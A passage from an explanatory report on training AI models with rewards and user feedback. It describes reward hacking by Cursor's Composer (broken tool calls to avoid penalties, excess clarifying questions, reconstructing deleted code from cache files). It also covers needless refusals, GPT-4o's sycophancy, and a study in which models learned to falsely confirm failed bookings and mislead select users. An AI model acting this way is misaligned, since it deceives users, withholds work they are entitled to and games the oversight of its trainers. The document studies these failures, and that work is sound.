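Composer acts through tool calls, which are formatted commands to read a file, run a program or change code. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

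For example, if the reward were +1 for success and −1 for failure, an honest attempt at a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training would make such attempts less probable. Some of that probability could shift to broken calls, which training never makes less probable because Cursor discarded those examples. On a task where Composer succeeds 80% of the time, an honest attempt would average +0.6, and a broken call would have no such advantage.

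The broken call was therefore a disguised way of abstaining, and it happened on roughly the tasks where abstaining might have been sensible. But the user got no working code and no warning that the task was too difficult.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, an honest attempt scores higher whenever it has any chance of success. The model then gains nothing by making a broken call, but it still doesn't learn when to admit that a task is beyond it. To teach that, the reward would need to include an honest option, such as a score of 0 for telling the user that the task will probably fail.

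Cursor used more precise correction for a later version. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) explained that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the reward for a whole session. When the model calls a tool that does not exist, the developers insert a hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint lowers the probability the model gives to the wrong tool and raises the probability of a valid one. For that turn only, training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint toward those it gives with the hint.

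### Questions in place of edits

In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. This was harder to recognize, because asking a question is often the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a lower reward for a bad edit by not making one. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward kept this incentive from ever reversing, and without intervention the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply.

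Cursor did not publish the exact flaw, but the following hypothetical example produces the same kind of incentive. An edit the user keeps earns 1, an edit the user undoes loses 3, and the user's answer to a question halves the chance that the next edit is wrong.

| Chance that an immediate edit is right | Edit at once | Ask a free question, then edit | Ask a question that costs 0.2, then edit |
|---|---|---|---|
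| 60% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

When questions carry no penalty, asking first is better in every row, even when the edit is 98% likely to be right. The same is true after each reply from the user, so a model that maximizes this reward would keep asking as long as any doubt remained. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, asking is better only when the edit is less than 90% likely to be right, and above that the model has an incentive to edit.

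A reward with only penalties would have a similar effect. If a kept edit scored 0, an undone edit scored -1 and a question scored 0, asking would have a higher expected reward than any edit the user might undo, even if the user's answer were useless.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for showing no suggestion, but there the incentive does reverse, because an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and showing nothing now does not improve the next suggestion. Abstaining also disrupts the user less in Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, while one who has asked Composer for a change has to read its question, reply and wait. A reward of 0 for abstaining is therefore roughly accurate for Tab but too high for Composer.

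Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize it, but did not publish the new formula. The company wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid unwanted changes, so a simple bonus for every edit would have caused a different problem. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists one test of how the model handles ambiguous requests and another that uses questions it should answer without editing any code.

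Measures of edit quality could have hidden the problem. Suppose a model edits code in response to 900 of 1,000 requests and users keep 80% of the edits, which gives 720 lasting edits. If it learns to edit only in the 600 safest cases and users keep 90% of those edits, the persistence rate rises but only 540 edits last. Dissatisfied messages might also become rarer, since many users would answer the question instead of complaining. The loss is visible in the edit rate, Composer's measure of coverage, which falls from 90% to 60%.

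Coding agents can also become too cautious for reasons other than training on rewards. Heule and Katz describe a model that began to refuse work as its context window, the text it can take into account at once, filled up, suggesting that the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced these refusals by changing the model's instructions.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Both failures are examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. Jackson and colleagues consider this a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any fault in how Cursor collects reactions or turns them into rewards. But they also argue that cheating is harder to sustain there, because real users want to finish their work and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. In their view, developers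 can treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the training.

The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition they state themselves. In both failures, it did not. Users may well have disliked the broken calls, but Cursor had discarded those examples. Users may also have found the extra questions tiresome, but the reward apparently did not give that enough weight to stop the questions. Cursor's staff had to repair both faults, and they found the second by watching the edit rate.

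Live use gives developers signs of trouble that simulated sessions cannot. In the discussion that ZenML summarizes, Cursor's team considered whether users switch to another model or stop using the product. These signals are slow, however, and they do not identify the behavior that drove a user away.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Some of Composer 2.5's training tasks required the model to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one case, it recovered the form of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds by using AI agents as monitoring tools. The scores alone would not have exposed them, but scores would not have exposed Composer's questions in live use either.

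Real users therefore help most with failures that they notice and that affect the reward. They offer little protection against failures that look like good work. In Kongsilp's simulation, for example, customers thanked the agent for booking changes that had failed.

### What acceptance and persistence miss

Acceptance is evidence that a programmer wanted a suggestion at that moment, which is different from the code being correct. Programmers may accept a line with a hidden bug, or accept a rough draft in order to rewrite it, and they may reject correct code because they planned a different solution. Tab's 25% threshold applies to the chance of acceptance, so a model could meet it with code that looks convincing but fails later.

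Persistence is a better test because it gives users time to reconsider, but five-hour training cycles limit that time. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If errors surfaced after 30 days on average, as in the earlier example with exponential delays, only about 0.7% would surface within five hours. Until an error surfaces, the faulty code counts as a success. Code can also persist because the user abandoned the project.

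Neither measure records how much harm an error did. An undone edit to a comment and an undone edit that deleted customer records may lower the persistence rate by the same amount. Cursor could give larger penalties for larger losses, but it would first have to find out about them, and most would occur outside its editor. The λ of 1/3 in Tab's simplified reward is Cursor's own judgment of how bad an interruption is. The programmers' reactions helped the model learn how likely they were to accept a suggestion, but not how much harm a bad one would do.

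Thumbs ratings would not fill these gaps. According to ZenML's summary, Cursor's team was wary of them because they overrepresent people who like to use such buttons and may not show whether the task succeeded.

Longer tasks may provide better evidence. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge finished work instead of a single edit. Cursor is moving its newer models toward such tasks. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that include programmers' interactions with agents, and for the later Grok 4.7 it weighted reinforcement learning toward problems that take many hours. A verdict on several hours of work is better evidence of whether the whole task succeeded, but weaker evidence of which edit the agent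 should have asked about first.

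## How training can drive a model to abstain from everything

Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits because its reward had a flaw. A model can also stop answering when its reward is correct. When a wrong answer carries a penalty of λ, a rational agent answers whenever its chance of being right is above the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ). In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that training on the same rewards and penalties can drive a language model toward refusing every question, including those it would almost always get right.

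Policy-gradient training only makes sampled replies that scored well a little more probable, whereas the agent compares the value of answering with the value of abstaining. If the model has almost stopped answering, very few samples contain an answer, so training has little chance to reinforce answering even where it would score better than abstaining.

Nearly all experiments on this problem use questions with known answers, so a program or a second model can grade every attempt. That makes the failure easy to study, but some of the remedies also depend on this grading.

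### Why the pull back to the starting model fades

Che and colleagues describe the choice to answer as a gate. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If p is the chance that the answer is right, the slope of the training objective with respect to v is

a(1 − a) × [p(1 + λ) − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket, p(1 + λ) − λ, is the expected value of answering. The second part comes from the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which pulls v back toward its starting value v₀ with strength β. Both parts are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times.

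For example, let λ be 4.5, which makes the answer threshold 82%, and let β be 0.01. The model starts by answering 88% of the time and is right 55% of the time. If every question were alike, the forces on v would be:

| Probability of answering | Average reward | Push from the reward | Pull back to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −1.30 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.74 | −0.37 | +0.005 |
| 1% | −0.015 | −0.015 | +0.0007 |
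| 0.01% | −0.00015 | −0.00015 | +0.00001 |

The force pulling the model back toward answering never exceeds a tenth of the force pushing it to abstain, so the model keeps abstaining more often, though at a slowing rate. For a β of 0.01, Che and colleagues estimate that the two forces would balance when the model answers about once in ten trillion times.

This penalty is also small for total abstention. For a model that starts by answering 88% of the time, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1/0.12, or about 2.1. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of about 0.02 points, while abstaining improves the score by 1.30. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, which standard reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't do, would prevent the collapse because the penalty would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero.

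### Three conditions for collapse

In the example, abstaining is the right policy because every question falls below the threshold. Abstaining from everything is a problem when some questions are worth answering. In that case, collapse requires three conditions.

First, answering everything must lose points on average, so the model's average accuracy must be below λ/(1 + λ). Good models can meet this condition when the penalty for errors, λ, is large. An assistant that is right 85% of the time loses an average of 0.5 points per answer if λ is 9.

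Second, the questions must share a gate. If each question had its own v, training would raise it for questions above the threshold and lower it for the others, and the model would approach the ideal policy. A shared gate has a common term that raises or lowers the probability of answering every question. Suppose 80% of questions are hard, with 25% accuracy, and 20% are easy, with 95% accuracy. With λ at 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.7. Weighted by their shares, the hard questions push the common term down with a force of 2.5, and the easy ones push it up with a force of 0.15. The gate can still learn to separate the two groups through a confidence signal, but in Che and colleagues' analysis that signal has a limited range, so the separation develops slowly.

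Third, the model must choose between answering and abstaining during training. Without that choice, there is no gate to close.

Under these conditions, the average training reward rises toward zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t units of training. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. As with Composer's clarifying questions, coverage reveals the problem. In a simulation with an average accuracy of 55%, the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions, but the trained model answered none when it always took the more probable of its two options, answering or abstaining.

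Coverage can eventually recover from this collapse, because the few answers the model still gives gradually concentrate on easy questions until answering gives a higher average reward than abstaining. But recovery time grows exponentially with how far the gate has to separate easy questions from hard ones, so a normal training run may end long before then.

### Models that stopped answering questions they could answer

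Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. They built the training mixture to meet the first condition, with 80% hard questions and 20% easy ones, and set λ at 4.5. The model had to start each response with a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer.

The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. Yet the model still knew the answers to most of these questions. It got about 94% to 97% of them right whenever the researchers forced it to answer.

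A second set of runs showed that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed that signal and changed nothing else, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient measured 0 and the penalty gradient was below 0.000000001. In the comparison run, the reward gradient was 108.

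The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when offered the option to refuse. It still collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end its median probability of answering was back at 100%, though the mean was 65% because it still refused some of the questions. This was a single run, so it shows that late recovery can happen but not how often.

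The experiments leave some doubt about whether ordinary assistants would collapse in the same way. All of the models came from one family, the researchers had chosen a mixture likely to cause collapse, and none of the models could refuse in its own words. But many models may meet the conditions for collapse. When the AA-Omniscience test launched with λ at 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues calculate that training any of the others on such a score would at first push it toward abstaining, assuming that it refuses whenever its confidence falls below a sharp threshold.

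### How group normalization changes the threshold

Standard GRPO can also change the threshold that the model learns, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of eight replies in which the model abstains seven times and answers once, with λ at 4.5:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | −4.5 |
| Group average | 0.125 | −0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.33 | 1.49 |
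| Normalized reward | +2.65 | −2.65 |

The division cancels the size of the penalty. An answer that is 70% likely to be right earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65 points, but its average normalized reward is 2.65 × (0.7 − 0.3) = +1.06, so training favors answering. In such groups the threshold is 50% whatever λ is, and the model learns to answer when its confidence is between 50% and 82%, where it should abstain.

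This happens only while the model gives fewer than about one answer per group. Once answers become more common, λ affects the balance again and pushes the probability of answering back down. For questions in that range, the model would settle at very roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it answers.

Che and colleagues confirmed the effect in a four-parameter gate that read a fixed signal from the language model. When answers were rare, setting λ to 1, 4 or 9 made no difference. Their full-model runs left out the division, so normalization did not cause the collapse there. The shift to 50% has not been tested in a full model.

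When every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model answers once in 1,000 times, 99.2% of groups of eight replies contain only abstentions. Some training methods discard these groups and sample new ones. That makes each step more effective but requires about 125 times as many samples, so the expected change per sample stays the same.

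### Fixed rewards for abstaining

Other teams have met similar failures with a three-valued reward, which gives fixed amounts for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a varying reward, r. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

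| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer threshold | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen answered 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped as soon as the threshold exceeded its average accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table. The test had only about 100 questions, but the pattern fits the first of Che and colleagues' conditions well.

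In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this failure an "abstention trap". They trained Llama-3.1-8B with small batches and rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and it came to abstain from every question in Natural Questions. Early in training, many groups of replies contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scored above average in those groups, so training kept reinforcing it before the model had learned to answer better.

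In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. With no reward for abstaining, the agent answered 49% of the questions correctly. With a reward of just 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of them and got none right, even though answering would have earned more on average whenever its chance of being right was above 5%. The likely reason is that rewards were normalized within each group of attempts. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward of 0.05 for abstaining count as much as one of 0.5. An agent that has not yet learned to search well would produce many such groups.

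A reward for abstaining can also have no effect. On open-ended math problems, Granite never said "I don't know" after training with an abstention reward of −0.25, because it had almost never given that answer and training can reinforce only answers the model samples.

Some models trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 have become more truthful without refusing everything. Che and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, these rewards set λ at 1, so shifting the threshold to 50% changes nothing. Second, the training questions may have been easy enough, or supplied with enough source material, that answering all of them earned more reward than abstaining.

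### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, checks whether the model can answer a question before it rewards abstaining. If at least one reply in the group is right, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention loses 1. If no reply is right, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use KARL's rewards and the other half reward only right answers, which encourages the model to try. In the second, all questions use KARL's rewards, to turn the remaining errors into abstentions. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage, the model stopped abstaining completely, and the second stage could not bring abstention back.

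Their results on Natural Questions, with the score per 100 questions calculated for two error costs:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Llama 8B, fixed rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 | −110.5 |
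| Qwen 7B, fixed rewards | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a reliability score that combines accuracy, errors and abstentions. When errors carry an explicit penalty, the ranking depends on the size of that penalty. KARL keeps more right answers than fixed rewards do, but also more wrong ones, and at a penalty of λ = 3 the fixed rewards score better than KARL for both models.

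KARL has no setting for how bad a wrong answer is. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 57% of the time, and KARL will then penalize abstaining. More attempts make this more likely, so the number of attempts partly determines how readily the model guesses.

Zhang and colleagues' method for search agents does have such a setting. They first measure p, the share of attempts at each training question that the agent gets right. Abstaining then earns a reward of 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. They lower this reward when the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch, and raise it when the agent abstains less often. Before that adjustment, answering is worthwhile above a 50% success rate when γ is 1, and above about 25% when γ is 0.2.

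With γ at 0.2, an agent that had first learned from examples of good searches refused 19% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but its accuracy on all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. An agent that started without those examples refused 25% of questions and got 46% right, so the method avoided the collapse that the 0.05 reward had caused. But Zhang and colleagues warn that tying the reward to past success may teach an agent to refuse more questions about minority cultures and other subjects on which models perform less well.

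A third approach leaves the rewards at 1, 0 and −1 and adjusts the result after normalization. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 − 2p to the normalized reward for abstaining, where p is the share of attempts in the group that were right. Changing the reward itself instead lowered average accuracy by 0.76 percentage points. A higher reward for abstaining raises the group average on hard questions, so the rare right answers get less credit. Adjusting after normalization kept accuracy almost unchanged and improved decisions about when to abstain on 17 of 31 test sets. This gain is modest, and each method was trained only once.

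### Reporting confidence in place of abstaining

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, which is scored with a proper scoring rule. In use, the system shows the answer only if the confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). Because the model always reports a confidence during training, abstention can't cut off the training signal.

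Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained a model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, though to improve calibration rather than to prevent collapse. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing, then tested it on similar questions and six other datasets.

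| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. A reward for abstaining helped much less, because it teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. The separate classifier performed nearly as well as RLCR but required a second large model. On the other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

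The reward for right answers is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty answers with 0% confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but useless. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. It can also occur when right answers are rewarded but the Brier score counts too heavily. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the reward subtracts twice the Brier score. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence then averages 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 points, which is less than the 0 points it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

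Tan and colleagues prove that a reward is safe from this exactly when, apart from a constant bonus for right answers, it is an average of the penalty exam's scores over different thresholds. The exam gives 1 point for a right answer and −λ for a wrong one. RLCR's reward is safe because it averages over evenly drawn thresholds, as in the earlier derivation of the Brier score.

RLCR's reward is just within the safe range. Chandak and colleagues' forecaster often said "Unknown" under this same reward, because an unlikely guess earns almost nothing more than an empty answer. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, for example by awarding 2 points for a right answer.

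Che and colleagues tested the 2-point version on the mixture that had caused the collapse. In three runs of the smaller model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, while the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In one run of the larger model, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%, with a Brier score of 0.05. A small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so these runs don't show that the model could learn to state its confidence in words.

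### Using these methods on live feedback

The collapse doesn't depend on who grades the answers. It could happen to any live assistant that meets the three conditions, where it would be harder to reverse. A model that answers one question in 10,000 gives 100 answers to a million questions, and users may rate only a few of them. A developer with an answer key can force the model to answer and find that it still knows the facts, but users who see "I don't know" provide no such evidence.

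Users who overlook mistakes would hide the problem. In the example with 85% accuracy and a λ of 9, suppose users notice only 40% of the wrong answers. The assistant then appears to be right 94% of the time, which is above the 90% threshold. Answering everything appears to gain 0.4 points per question but loses 0.5, so training would push the assistant to answer too often instead of too rarely.

KARL and TIAR are hard to apply to live conversations because they need several graded replies to the same question, and a user normally sees only one. Zhang and colleagues' method needs success rates measured in advance. A developer could generate the extra replies in the background, but someone would still have to grade them.

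The confidence report suits live feedback better in one respect, because the system can set a threshold for each user after training. But with this method the system learns by answering every question, including those it should abstain from. Suppose an assistant with λ at 4.5 receives 1,000 questions, and 300 of its answers fall below the 82% confidence threshold, with an average accuracy of 60%. If the developer shows users those 300 answers to collect their reactions, users receive 120 wrong answers that they would not have seen had the assistant abstained, and the net score falls by 360 points. A developer may find that acceptable for questions about film trivia, but it is not acceptable for questions about drug doses.

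The developer can instead have the model write the 300 answers, hide them from users, and ask experts to check a random sample, as in the audit of withheld tenancy answers. Nobody relies on a doubtful answer this way, but the labels cost money and arrive later. Only forecasts can be graded without experts, because they can eventually be compared with what happened.

Training only on the answers that users see would make the feedback one-sided again. Che and colleagues simulated a similar gap by removing the training signal whenever confidence was below a 75% threshold. Confidence that started too high fell until it reached the threshold and then stopped, ending at 74.99% in one case. A live system could get stuck in the same way. Suppose an answer with a 20% chance of being right stays at just under 75% confidence. The system withholds it from a user with a λ of 3, so that user is safe. But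 a user with a λ of 1 has a threshold of 50%, so the system would show the answer and lose 0.6 points on average.

Reactions also depend on whether users notice errors. If users notice only 40% of errors, an answer that is 70% likely to be right will draw no complaint 88% of the time. A model trained on those reactions would learn to report 88% confidence, and with λ at 4.5 the system would show the answer and lose 0.65 points on average. The scoring rule would still be working as intended, since 88% is the correct probability that the user won't complain.

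## Ratings given before and after the consequences are known

Errors that users overlook make a model look better than it is, and training on users' ratings can also make the model worse, because most people rate an answer before they have acted on it. An early rating reflects what the user expects to happen, and a model can raise that expectation without being right. If an assistant assures a tenant that there is still a month to reply to an eviction notice, the tenant may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and discover weeks later that the deadline was ten days. The tenant would then know that the answer was wrong, which bears on p, and how much harm it did, which bears on λ, so a second rating would provide evidence about both.

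### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, fully released on April 25, 2025, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

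OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". A small shift in weights can be enough to make flattery score higher than an honest correction. Suppose the main signal scores the correction 1 point above flattery, while users' ratings score flattery 3 points above the correction. If the ratings have 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the correction scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher overall. If the ratings have 30%, flattery scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points higher.

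Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests counted thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly repeated the measure the model had trained on. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add such a test and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when A/B results are good.

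In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

### Misleading only the users who reward it

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice once many people used it, but an earlier experiment had produced a model that misled only a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users, whose thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings came from a second model, and the team used KTO to train the first model on the rated conversations. They repeated this cycle in four settings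 until the ratings stopped improving.

| What the simulated user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Support for a harmful desire, in a therapy-like chat | To encourage it |
| A booking, when the booking tool has failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| A view on a political question | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

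The booking task is the closest to abstention because the honest reply was that the model could not make the booking. Simulated users tended to rate that reply badly. They gave their ratings before the trip and could not see the tool fail, so they approved of false confirmations.

In the therapy setting, the team then reduced the share of users who reward harmful encouragement to 2%. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. If honest advice pleases the other 98% and displeases these users, misleading only these users raises approval from 98% to 100%, which an A/B test would record as a small improvement.

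The remedies only partly worked. Filling up to 75% of the training data with safety examples made little difference in the therapy setting. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped inventing confirmations and instead began discouraging people from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

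Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and designed some of them to reward bad behavior. They also describe the setting about risky decisions as unrealistic. Their experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but it doesn't measure how many people would give them.

### Ratings from people who came to regret their actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later examined more than 500,000 rated interactions between real users and Anthropic's assistant Claude in *Who's in Charge?* A classifier flagged conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message to a partner. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

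Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. They were far below average when users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. Users in the first group had not discovered their mistake, while many of those who sent messages had already seen the result.

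That contrast calls for some caution because the classifier found such actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, which makes low ratings likely. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so the data do not show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

These cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% and had taken such actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to report it.

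The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to provoke the flagged behavior, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. This had little effect on how often the behavior occurred, so the reward model neither favored it, as users appeared to, nor reliably discouraged it.

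### How people rate "I don't know"

A model can lose approval by abstaining even when abstaining is the better choice. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with prepared AI replies. Some participants saw only answers, half of them true and half false. For the others, two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a short explanation such as "I found conflicting information". Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

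Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The published averages imply satisfaction ratings of about 3.8 for a true answer and 3.0 for a false one. Refusals without an explanation averaged 1.2. An explanation raised this to 1.9 when refusals were infrequent, but made no significant difference when there were four refusals.

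If these ratings were used as a training reward, the penalty for errors, λ, would be negative. A true answer is rated 2.6 points higher than an unexplained refusal and a false answer 1.8 points higher, so λ would be −1.8/2.6, or about −0.7. The model would earn more reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong than by admitting ignorance. Even compared with the best-rated refusals, λ would be about −0.6.

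The penalty largely disappeared when participants rated the whole system. Their overall evaluations, which included trust, competence and usefulness, did not differ significantly between systems that never refused and systems that refused up to 22% of the time. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people similarly found a system that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that never refused by about 0.4 points.

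Participants did not consider a system's answers more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. They were right, because half of the answers were false in every group, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice and reward a system whose refusals did remove errors. Participants also didn't act on the answers, so false ones had no consequences for them.

### Hedges that help and hedges that don't

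A model can hedge instead of refusing, by adding a phrase such as "I'm not certain" to its answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty raised people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. The benefit depends on whether the hedges appear on the answers that are wrong.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges that researchers put on every wrong reply and no correct ones with hedges that a model placed itself. With the researchers' hedges, people's acceptance of wrong replies fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct replies hardly changed (79% and 74%). When the model chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on wrong replies, and acceptance of those replies fell less, from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of the correct replies that it hedged by mistake fell from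 87% to 49%. The differences for the model's own hedges were not statistically significant, so those figures are rough.

In ordinary answers, hedges are poor warnings of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The published rates imply that about 444 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. A user who rejected every hedged answer would avoid about 110 of those errors but accept the other 334, and would also reject about 62 right answers.

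People also differ in how they use a warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants became less willing to rely on the AI after noticing that its stated certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. Others did not check the answers even when the system displayed its uncertainty, because they trusted the AI. A wrong answer may harm these users as much with a warning as without one.

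### Asking for the rating after the purchase

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay feedback on a conversation until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome of the user's decision.

The method uses two values. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given their beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected benefit according to a separate model of the world, which predicts the consequences of the user's decision. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs about a product, such as how sharp a television's screen is, but this does not change the product itself.

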